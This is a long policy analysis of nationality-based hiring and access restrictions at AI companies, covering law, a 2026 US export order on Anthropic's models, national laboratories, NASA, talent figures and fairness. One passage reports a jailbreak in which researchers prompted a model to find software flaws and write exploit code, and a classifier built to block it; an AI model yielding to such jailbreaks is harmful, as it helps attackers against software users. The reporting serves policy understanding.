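British law is stricter about nationality discrimination but has a broader exception for national security. Under the Equality Act 2010, race includes nationality, so a London AI company that refused to hire Chinese citizens would be discriminating by race, and an argument like Farah's would fail. But section 192 of the Act permits proportionate measures to safeguard national security. It does not require a government order, so a private company could invoke it to justify its own ban. Britain also has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, so employers have less reason to treat staff differently by nationality.

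European Union law gives a Chinese engineer less protection from nationality discrimination than it gives an EU citizen. The EU's free-movement rules forbid such discrimination against citizens of member states. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers ethnic origin but not differences of treatment based on nationality. Member states can add further protections.

A British company that relied on section 192 would have to persuade an employment tribunal that its ban was proportionate. The tribunal would probably ask whether the company had first tried controls on all staff. A company whose engineers could still copy the weights to a laptop would struggle to show that it had.

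## What happened where nationality-based restrictions were imposed

No American AI company is publicly known to have closed jobs to a particular nationality on its own initiative. The evidence on the effects of such rules therefore comes from restrictions imposed by the US government, which issued an order to one AI company in June 2026, restricts visitors at its nuclear weapons laboratories, and has barred Chinese nationals from NASA. In each case, it matters whether the rule kept out the people who posed the danger and whether there is evidence that it prevented a loss.

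### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main demand, which was that Anthropic get an individual licence, until further notice, before releasing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere.

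The order made no exceptions for allies, for particular jobs or for Anthropic's own staff. Under its terms, a Chinese engineer with a green card could keep using the models, while a British colleague on a work visa could not.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models that night for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also divided colleagues inside the company because it specifically named foreign employees. Anthropic has not published how many people this affected. According to NDTV's *US Order on AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, employees were still debating the government's motives several days later, and one asked whether officials wanted the company to exist at all.

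### The government's reasons

Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code exploiting one.

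An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless different officials were involved.

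Foreign staff lost access because of the deemed-export rule, not because of coercion. The government did not publicly allege that a foreign employee had leaked anything or come under pressure. The order is therefore poor evidence about rules designed to stop coerced insiders, but it shows how quickly the government can cut an AI company's foreign employees off from their work.

Nationality was also a strange criterion for the danger officials described, since Americans can jailbreak a model as easily as anyone else. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order points out that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but restricted foreigners from every country. The letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models made possible.

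Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for that explanation on 18 June in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and what would lead the Commerce Department to lift the order. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to. The department has published very little of its case for the order, which may be stronger than it looks from outside.

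### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could apparently use Mythos 5 but not the version with more safeguards.

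The exemption depended on where people worked. The published passages did not require employers to check anyone's relatives, travel or even citizenship. If officials had seen foreign employees as a major danger in themselves, they would probably not have readmitted them as a group after two weeks, unless the companies had given private assurances.

Semafor also reports that American officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A list of hostile countries would not have excluded that company, because South Korea is an American ally and the concern was about the company's ties.

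Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He cited the bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, according to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing controls.

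Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company had trained with the government's help. In over 99 per cent of cases, it blocked the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier applied to every user, and it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for testing. None of the published commitments involved vetting employees or limiting their access by nationality.

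### Whether the order improved security

The order could have helped if the jailbreak was serious, because taking the models offline for more than two weeks gave the government time to protect its own systems. But the public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, though the company had an obvious interest in that result. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

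The shutdown also took a useful tool away from cyber defenders. More than 100 security experts asked the government to reverse it, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026). They wrote that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good, and that Chinese models were only months behind. A person quoted in the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* complained that the order kept the model from foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using it for cyber defence.

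Even if the shutdown did improve security, the improvement could not be attributed to the nationality rule. Anthropic shut out everyone, so no one could observe the effect of shutting out only foreigners. The remedy for the jailbreak was a filter for all users. Anthropic made its promises to the government after officials had shown that they could take its best products off the market, and an order that ignored nationality could have had the same effect.

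A rule against all foreigners also does diplomatic damage that a rule aimed only at China would not. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the episode showed allies they could lose access to a leading model overnight. It predicts that this will strengthen Europe's efforts to build its own models and push other countries towards models whose weights anyone can download, including Chinese ones.

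### The proposal to bar foreign employees

Before the June order, officials had considered going further. According to Just Security's summary of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, industry objections kept a bar on foreign employees' access to the most advanced models out of President Trump's executive order of 2 June on AI security. The Financial Times reports that in the days before the letter to Anthropic, companies were still trying to make sure foreign researchers could keep working on the most advanced models, so they evidently did not think the matter was settled.

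Nobody has published a draft of the proposal. It isn't clear whether it would have covered permanent residents, whether it would have stopped people from using a model or only from copying its weights, or whether fear of coercion was one of the reasons for it.

Slightly more is known about OpenAI's objections. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), relying on The Information, reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. That argument concerns the harm a ban would do, not whether it would keep secrets safer, so the industry's success in this dispute is not evidence that a ban wouldn't improve security.

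The idea could also return without public notice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October the administration was working with an unpublished framework for releasing advanced models. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework contains conditions on foreign staff.

### The national laboratories

The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, three of which (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress passed a defence law that barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of these three laboratories and of the plants that make weapons parts, starting on 15 April 2025. The energy secretary can exempt a person after certifying to Congress that admitting them is in the national security interest.

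The law did not extend the ban to the other 14 laboratories, which do mostly unclassified science, and the department decides case by case there. It calls a stay of up to 30 days a visit and a longer one an assignment, and it runs counterintelligence checks on people from countries it considers sensitive. According to figures senators have cited, about 40,000 foreign citizens received access to the laboratories in the 2023 fiscal year, including nearly 8,000 from China or Russia. These totals are a poor measure of exposure to secrets, because they count a chemist who uses an X-ray machine for a week the same as a researcher who stays for two years.

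Senator Tom Cotton's Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act, or GATE Act, would extend the ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries. It too would allow waivers. Cotton introduced it in March 2025, and it had not become law by January 2026, when he and ten other senators asked the energy secretary to impose a ban on Chinese nationals himself. Congress does not appear to have passed it since. The bill will expire if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

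The best argument that restrictions at the laboratories protect something comes from a 2022 report by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company. It identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research, some of it on military technology. Fifteen of them had been permanent staff. A ban on Chinese citizens would have prevented many of these scientists from gaining experience at Los Alamos and taking it back to China. But most of the moves were probably legal, and Strider describes recruitment through money and prestige, not threats.

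The known insider cases fit a nationality rule less well. In 1999, amid suspicion that China had obtained the design of an American warhead, Congress temporarily barred citizens of sensitive countries from the laboratories, again with waivers. The ban would not have applied to the main suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, because he had become an American citizen. The government did not prove that he had spied for anyone, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling secret data.

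Twenty years later another Los Alamos scientist, Turab Lookman, admitted lying to a counterintelligence officer about his application to a Chinese recruitment programme. He was not a Chinese citizen either, but his case did fit a rule about conduct. In 2019 the Energy Department had forbidden its staff and its contractors' staff to join such programmes.

No public study compares losses at the weapons laboratories before and after April 2025. A comparison would be difficult even with access to the files, because the ban added to protections that were already strong. Classified work already required a clearance, so a Chinese visitor to Livermore in 2024 could not attend discussions of warheads.

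### NASA

Chinese nationals working on NASA projects began to lose access to its computer systems and meetings in early September 2025. The agency soon confirmed that it was restricting their access to its buildings, materials and networks to protect its work. The people affected had valid US visas. They included contractors, graduate students and university scientists, because NASA directly employs almost only American citizens. NASA announced no exceptions and no procedure for requesting one, and it did not connect the decision to any particular theft or threat.

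A 2011 law, the Wolf Amendment, already barred NASA from spending money on joint work with China's government or Chinese-owned companies without special approval. The law did not require NASA to exclude individuals because of their citizenship, so the 2025 decision to do so went beyond it.

NASA had imposed a similar restriction in 2013. That March the FBI arrested Bo Jiang, a Chinese contractor at a NASA research centre in Virginia, as he was leaving for China with a laptop. NASA stopped granting new access to citizens of China and several other countries while it reviewed its security. The laptop turned out to contain no secrets, and Jiang pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for breaking NASA's computer rules, mainly by downloading films and pornography.

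In the autumn NASA refused to let Chinese scientists attend a conference on planets outside the solar system. American astronomers threatened a boycott. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the 2011 law, wrote that NASA had misread it, and the agency reversed its decision. Officials can stretch a restriction well beyond its purpose, as NASA did here by applying the law to a conference on openly published astronomy.

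It is not known whether NASA's 2025 exclusion has protected anything, because the agency has not said how many people it removed or what they had access to. It may have, since NASA has technology worth stealing, including export-controlled rocket and satellite components, and an excluded contractor can't copy files from its network.

### After the arrest at OpenAI

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, gave supporters of restrictions a new example to cite. In the same week, Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger limits on AI, published an "America First AI Policy" platform that includes visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The arrest may not have prompted the proposal, since groups usually spend more than a few days preparing a policy platform.

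Two weeks later, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026) reported that advocacy groups saw foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google as a security threat and blamed a lack of federal oversight. The word "unvetted" in the headline suggests vetting as a remedy at least as much as exclusion.

Visa restrictions would have come too late for Alfozan. He had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had a green card before he joined OpenAI, according to Dwoskin and colleagues. He was also a part-time partner at a venture capital fund that aims to expand the technology industry in the Middle East. A company that reviewed outside jobs and foreign business ties would have had reason to ask him about this role, although many harmless investors have similar connections.

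OpenAI detected the recording device without any rule about nationality. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company told the Associated Press it had used its own AI models to study the recorder and identify who had planted it. OpenAI fired the accused employee, Alfozan, and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It also had evidence that he planned to hide more devices around the building. ABC News reports that the FBI arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. The investigation might therefore have failed if it had taken much longer.

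The Justice Department responded with a prosecution. Since then, neither Congress nor the administration is publicly known to have adopted a rule barring foreign nationals from particular jobs at AI companies.

### From laboratories to AI companies

The same nationality-based restriction would have different effects at a weapons laboratory, at NASA and at an AI company, because foreign nationals play a different role in each.

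| | Weapons laboratories | NASA | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular staff | mostly US citizens, many with clearances | almost all US citizens | many researchers from abroad |
| People a ban mainly removes | visitors and temporary researchers | contractors, students and university partners | employees, some in central jobs |
| Most valuable secrets | classified, with a separate clearance rule | unclassified but export-controlled technology, and some classified work | mostly unclassified, and widely known among research staff |
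| Exceptions | waiver by the energy secretary | none announced | a licence or exemption, where export law applies |

A weapons laboratory can exclude Chinese citizens without much effect on its main work, because clearance rules already bar nearly all of them from that work. At an AI company, the same ban would remove people who design and train the models. If the company's other controls were weak, the ban would also improve security more than it does at a laboratory, because no clearance rule protects the company's secrets. The laboratories' experience is therefore a poor guide to how much a ban would disrupt an AI company or improve its security.

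Waivers don't transfer easily to companies either. The energy secretary can consult intelligence agencies before admitting a particular physicist. A company cannot see intelligence files, and it would be judging employees it badly wants to keep. As in the June order, regulators may instead exempt everyone. The rule covered all of Anthropic's foreign staff, and the Commerce Department exempted them all in one sentence without publicly sorting them by risk.

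The lack of known thefts after a ban is also weak evidence that the ban works. An organisation that suffers a serious insider theft once every five years on average, at random, would have had about a 78 per cent chance of suffering none in the 15 months since NASA's exclusion. A ban that halved the rate of theft would have raised that chance to about 88 per cent. Even ten years without a theft would be only modest evidence that the ban had helped, since this would happen about 14 per cent of the time without the ban and 37 per cent with it. Investigators can also take decades to discover a spy, as they did with the diplomat Victor Rocha, so an organisation may have lost secrets during years with no known thefts.

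## The cost in researchers

A company that adopts a nationality rule loses the people it excludes, and it may also lose colleagues who resent the rule and applicants who go elsewhere. The size of the loss depends on how many of its researchers come from abroad. No leading AI company publishes that number, as Just Security points out.

The few public details about individual teams suggest that they depend heavily on researchers born abroad. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All were immigrants who had studied in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), The Star's reprint of a New York Times article. Eleven star recruits are not a typical team, though, and we can't tell from birthplace how many of the seven were still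 Chinese citizens.

### What the common figures count

The most quoted estimate is that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 report by Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Voices of Innovation* lists the 100 AI researchers at American institutions with the most papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest scores on an index combining the two. Because the lists overlap, they contain 217 people. At least 152 of them were born abroad or had attended high school or earned a university degree there, so an American with a master's from Oxford could count.

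About 74 per cent of the 217 held university posts while publishing the work, so the figure mostly describes eminent professors. It may still be roughly right for companies, because the share was 69 per cent among the 100 most cited, most of whom worked in industry. Only 50 of the 217 came from China. Abdulla and Chahal made no claim about anyone's legal status, but they thought most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group had arrived before 2010, which would have given many of them time to become citizens.

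The 38 per cent figure that Mahmood gave Congress comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and defined their origin as the country where they earned their first degree. By that measure, 38 per cent of top researchers working in the United States in 2022 were of Chinese origin and 37 per cent were of American origin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The two groups' combined share was lower in 2019, at 58 per cent, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*.

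A first degree is a poor guide to citizenship. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley. Counting by first degree would class him as American, and would class a naturalised American with a degree from Peking University as Chinese. Yet the same article describes the researchers in MacroPolo's data as being "from China" and refers to the contribution of "Chinese nationals". Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* (2019) similarly bases its headline on where 113 authors had studied, not on their citizenship.

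The figures on *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a website that uses MacroPolo's name without identifying who runs it, are not safe to use. One of them, that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States, also appears in Just Security, where Khawam and Schnabel credit it to MacroPolo. The website puts the share who stay in China at 11 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank that has taken over MacroPolo's project, puts it at 69 per cent, which would leave at most 31 per cent for the United States and everywhere else. The website also reports only 4,622 authors for about 9,000 papers, while NeurIPS alone had 25,677 authors for 5,823 papers in 2025.

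Two other figures are easy to confuse with CSET's 70 per cent. An older CSET report found that about 70 per cent of the immigrants whom AI companies sponsored for permanent residency had studied at American universities. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* repeats the claim that two-thirds of top AI start-ups depend on immigrants, but that claim is about founders, not staff.

| Figure | Group studied | What a person or company needed to count |
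|---|---|---|
| 70% | 217 leading authors at US institutions, 2010–21 | birth, high school or any degree abroad |
| 38% | top NeurIPS authors working in the US, 2022 | first degree from China |
| 57% | NeurIPS authors worldwide, 2025 | first degree from China |
| about 70% | immigrants sponsored by AI companies for residency | study at a US university |
| 66% | 50 promising US AI start-ups, 2019 | at least one immigrant founder |

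None of these figures measures citizenship. A company that barred Chinese citizens would probably lose a smaller share of its researchers than the 38 per cent suggests, because some of those researchers have naturalised. It could lose more if it barred everyone with close family in China, since naturalised staff often still have parents there.

### Movement between the two countries

The New York Times reported in October 2026 that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times also ran the article, as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that one researcher as having moved from the United States to China.

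The ratio compares where researchers took their first degrees with where they now work, rather than counting moves. It comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published that September. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang sampled more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025 and used AI tools to help process the data. They found 30 people with Chinese first degrees working in the United States for every one with an American first degree working in China, down from 46 in 2022.

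Part of the imbalance reflects the larger number of Chinese-educated researchers. In the 2025 data, 57 per cent of authors had first degrees from China and 13 per cent from the United States, a ratio of about 4.4 to one. Allowing for that, a Chinese-educated researcher was about seven times as likely to work in America as an American-educated one was to work in China (30 ÷ 4.4).

The ratio also leaves out the people who matter most for security. Someone who takes a first degree in Beijing, spends five years at an American AI company and then goes home appears in the data as a Chinese researcher working in China. The 30-to-1 figure therefore doesn't measure how many people take knowledge from American companies back to China.

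The Carnegie Endowment study also shows that the share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a similar figure from The Economist. But the share of researchers in the United States with Chinese first degrees also rose, by 4 percentage points, which brings MacroPolo's 38 per cent to about 42 per cent. American institutions now employ a smaller share of the world's top AI researchers than they did in 2022, and depend more on people educated in China.

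Most Chinese-origin researchers who come to the United States have stayed. A December 2025 Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at one. That period included a pandemic, strained relations between the two governments and rapid growth in China's AI industry. But most of it came before the latest visa restrictions and research cuts. Experts cited by IANS caution that many people in the 2025 data chose America years earlier, so the effects of those policies may not show yet.

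### What suspicion did to scientists before

The closest precedent is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft that benefited China. It came to include academics, such as Charles Lieber, accused of hiding Chinese funding or posts. In late 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants, about a quarter of whom had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped several prominent cases, including one against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer. Matthew Olsen, the department official who ended the programme in February 2022, said he had found no bias in its decisions but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception.

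For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer, and many of those who had thought about leaving may never do so.

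The same researchers also tracked actual departures, using the institutional addresses on scientific papers. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75 per cent after the programme began. The share of leavers who went to China rose from about half in 2010 to two-thirds in 2021. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Chinese universities were recruiting hard and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere. The departures are moderately good evidence that suspicion drove people out, but they can't show how many left for that reason.

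Studies with comparison groups are more informative. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, investigated about 250 scientists over undisclosed foreign ties, and more than 100 lost their jobs. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) compared American scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China with those who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially on measures that included citations. Most scientists in the first group had never been investigated.

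Robert Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used a similar method to study the wider effects of tension between the two countries. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. In both cases, they more often chose other English-speaking countries. Anti-Chinese sentiment also appeared to reduce the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent.

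### From universities to AI companies

University scientists had reasons to be afraid that mostly don't apply to AI engineers. They depended on federal grants, and an omission on a disclosure form could lead to a criminal charge. An engineer whose company moves them off a project isn't threatened with prison. AI companies also pay far more than universities. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth over $100 million, and someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares has a strong reason to put up with an unpleasant rule.

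High pay also makes researchers easier to lose, because competitors will spend heavily to hire them. A leading AI engineer can change jobs in weeks, while a professor may wait years for a suitable post elsewhere. In 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. He wrote that about 40 per cent of his decision was due to Anthropic's statements about China, which the company had called an adversarial nation. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had not restricted his work because of his nationality. This is only one case, but it shows that a large salary doesn't always outweigh feeling unwelcome.

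Yao's new employer was also part of an American company. If one company adopted a nationality rule, most of the researchers it drove out would probably move to its American competitors, which would hurt the company but do little harm to the country. If the government imposed the rule on every company, those researchers would have to go abroad or leave the field. The university studies are a better guide to a government rule than to one company's policy, because scientists could not escape federal prosecutors by changing universities.

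### What leavers take with them

Losing researchers can be a security problem as well as a commercial one. Even those who take no files remember which training methods worked. Trade-secret law forbids passing on confidential methods, though an American company would struggle to enforce it inside China. California law generally voids agreements not to join a competitor, so a company there usually can't stop a former employee from working for a Chinese rival.

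People already make that move by choice. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that another researcher, also called Yao Shunyu, left OpenAI for the Chinese technology company Tencent. It also describes Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the US, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, one of the country's leading AI companies. Nothing suggests that suspicion drove either of them out.

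Suppose an American lab dismissed 200 citizens of a hostile state, S, as in the earlier example. With no controls, S would try to coerce two of the 200 each year, and if half gave in, about one person a year would hand over secrets. If one in ten of those dismissed joined a company in S, 20 people would take what they remembered there. Coercion would take 20 years to compromise that many people. A coerced insider can do more damage than a former employee, by copying files and supplying new secrets for years, but a mass dismissal could still easily make the leak worse.

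A company can avoid most of this by moving existing staff to other work and applying the rule only to new hires. Supporters of restrictions can then reply that any researcher a company hires may later leave with its secrets. In Carnegie's follow-up, 13 of 100 researchers had left American institutions after six years. At that rate, a lab with 200 Chinese-origin researchers would lose 26 to employers abroad, including some in China, or to other careers.

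Sources disagree about how much China gains when America loses a researcher. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) calls the contest for AI talent largely zero-sum, since each Chinese-born researcher whom the United States attracts is one fewer for China. This overstates the case if researchers who avoid America go to Canada or Britain, as the students in Flynn's study often did. China also needs returnees less than it used to. Hsiao's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces researchers who work on its leading models without ever having trained, worked or published abroad. But these researchers can't know an American company's unpublished methods, so a returnee who does is still valuable.

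Some of what departing researchers know is hard to write down. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a Singapore-based analyst, predicts that elite researchers will still be able to cross borders but that students and mid-career engineers will find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says, meaning the know-how people pick up by working together. Less movement would protect some American secrets, but it would also keep Chinese researchers' know-how from reaching American companies.

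### Closing only a few roles

A narrow rule would directly affect very few people. If a company closed 20 jobs to Chinese citizens, and Chinese citizens currently held eight of them, it could move those eight people to other projects and might lose none of them. The larger risk is how everyone else would react. In an earlier example, such a rule was worth $20 million a year. If each researcher who left because of it cost $5 million to replace, four extra departures a year, only 2 per cent of a group of 200, would cancel the benefit.

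Nobody has measured whether such a small rule would provoke that reaction. The China Initiative suggests it could, because charges against 148 people worried a large part of a profession. But scientists couldn't tell who would be charged next, whereas a company can publish the list of closed jobs and promise not to extend it. That promise is less believable after the government cut off all of Anthropic's foreign staff from two models overnight in June 2026.

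China's own policies also limit how many people it would gain. An engineer who goes home may now need official approval to travel abroad again. ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025) lists other complaints from Chinese scientists, including censorship that blocks foreign research, corruption in grant-making and compulsory classes on Xi Jinping's political thought. China is trying to offset these drawbacks with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. Its travel curbs probably still make returning less attractive to someone who already has a good job in California.

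An American company that drives out a Chinese researcher today may have to replace them from a smaller pool. If China keeps its best engineers from leaving, American companies can recruit fewer of them, and American visa rules narrow the supply further. According to Brookings, the success rate for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled workers, fell from 46.1 per cent in the 2021 fiscal year to 14.6 per cent in 2024.

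### Faster citizenship

Dwoskin and colleagues report that OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan wants an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign hires. This would shorten a slow process. In 2023, CSET put the wait for a common type of employment-based green card at about four years for Chinese applicants and at least 11 for Indian applicants. The five-year wait for citizenship usually starts only once they have the green card.

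Citizenship would end any need for an export licence and free the engineer from relying on a Chinese consulate for a passport. People who feel settled may also be less likely to leave.

But citizenship would not put relatives beyond the state's reach, as the cases of William Sebold and Shohret Hoshur showed. A new citizen isn't safe on a visit home either. In 2025 China reportedly stopped a Chinese American employee of the US Commerce Department from leaving after he went there to see family.

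Faster citizenship could still reduce the state's leverage indirectly. Adult citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards without a queue, while permanent residents can't sponsor parents. An engineer who naturalised four years sooner could bring their parents to California that much sooner, if the Chinese authorities let them go. A brother or sister would typically wait more than a decade.

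The proposal would also weaken any rule based on citizenship, because more people with family in China would soon be exempt from it. A government that wanted both faster citizenship and protection against coercion would have to check family ties after naturalisation or apply the same controls to everyone.

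## Who bears the burden, and whether that is fair

Thomas Wong grew up in a Chinese-speaking household, graduated from West Point and served in the Balkans with the US Army. When he joined the foreign service, security officers barred him from working in China and suggested he could be vulnerable to "foreign influence". According to The Japan Times (2024), he fought the decision for years before taking up a post in Beijing in 2023.

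Wong was an American citizen, but his case illustrates the main moral objection to nationality-based restrictions. If police in Chengdu threaten an engineer's mother to get her employer's secrets, the engineer and her mother are the victims. A company that bars the engineer from the job in advance treats her as a suspect and penalizes her for a crime that someone else might commit against her.

### Paying for someone else's crime

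Supporters of restrictions can answer that people sometimes have to bear a burden through no fault of their own, as when health authorities quarantine travellers who sat near someone with an infection. But a quarantine is short and does not reflect on the traveller's character. A company could make its restrictions more like a quarantine by protecting the pay and seniority of anyone it reassigns and by setting a date to review the rule.

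Banks face a similar crime. In Dublin in 2009, a gang held the girlfriend of a junior Bank of Ireland employee, along with members of her family, until he had taken €7.6 million from his branch. Banks try to prevent this with time locks and two-person rules, and they still hire people who have families. The comparison only partly supports neutral measures, because nearly every bank clerk has someone a gang could seize, while a foreign state has far more power over some employees' relatives than over others'.

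Ties-based vetting is more open to this objection than a nationality rule, because as a company gets better at finding people a state could threaten, it turns away potential victims more consistently. In the earlier example, ties-based vetting would probably refuse Lin, the American with parents in Chengdu, and accept Zhou, the Chinese citizen whose family has emigrated.

### Judging one person by a group

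Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to what is true of their group on average. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended many uses of it. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he points out that people who buy sports cars pay for the way most sports-car owners drive, even if they could prove that they drive carefully. American courts are stricter about groups that discrimination law protects. Starr notes in *Statistical Discrimination* (2023) that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let group statistics excuse otherwise illegal discrimination.

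According to Jason's review of Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Schauer also argued that testing individuals still involves generalising. Vetting Lin's family ties uses a more specific generalisation than a passport rule, but it still judges her by what other people have done.

Schauer would first ask whether the generalisation is sound. Chinese citizens are almost certainly more likely than their colleagues to have close relatives whom the Chinese government can reach. There is no comparable evidence that they are more likely to hand over secrets under threat. Supporters of a restriction can justify it by the claim about relatives alone, but then they shouldn't describe the people it excludes as likely thieves.

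Schauer opposed singling out young Middle Eastern men at airports, even if the generalisation behind it was sound. He thought staff would give too much weight to ethnicity because it is so visible, and that the burden would fall mostly on one group. Checking everyone instead would usually mean only that travellers had to arrive 30 minutes earlier.

That last reason depends on how burdensome it is to treat everyone alike. If 1,000 employees each lost 30 minutes a week to approvals and checks, the company would lose 500 hours a week, or the work of about 12 people. A leading AI company could bear that loss to avoid barring people from jobs because of their nationality. RAND's strictest measures for protecting ideas might require some researchers to live on a guarded site. If the company required this of all its researchers, it might not be able to keep them.

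The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, quoted in Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), says we treat people as individuals if we use all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available. This offers a test of whether a more detailed check is needed. A company filling 20 jobs can easily ask applicants where their close relatives live, so a rule based only on passports fails the test. Asking the same of the tens of thousands of foreign citizens who visit the national laboratories each year would take much more work.

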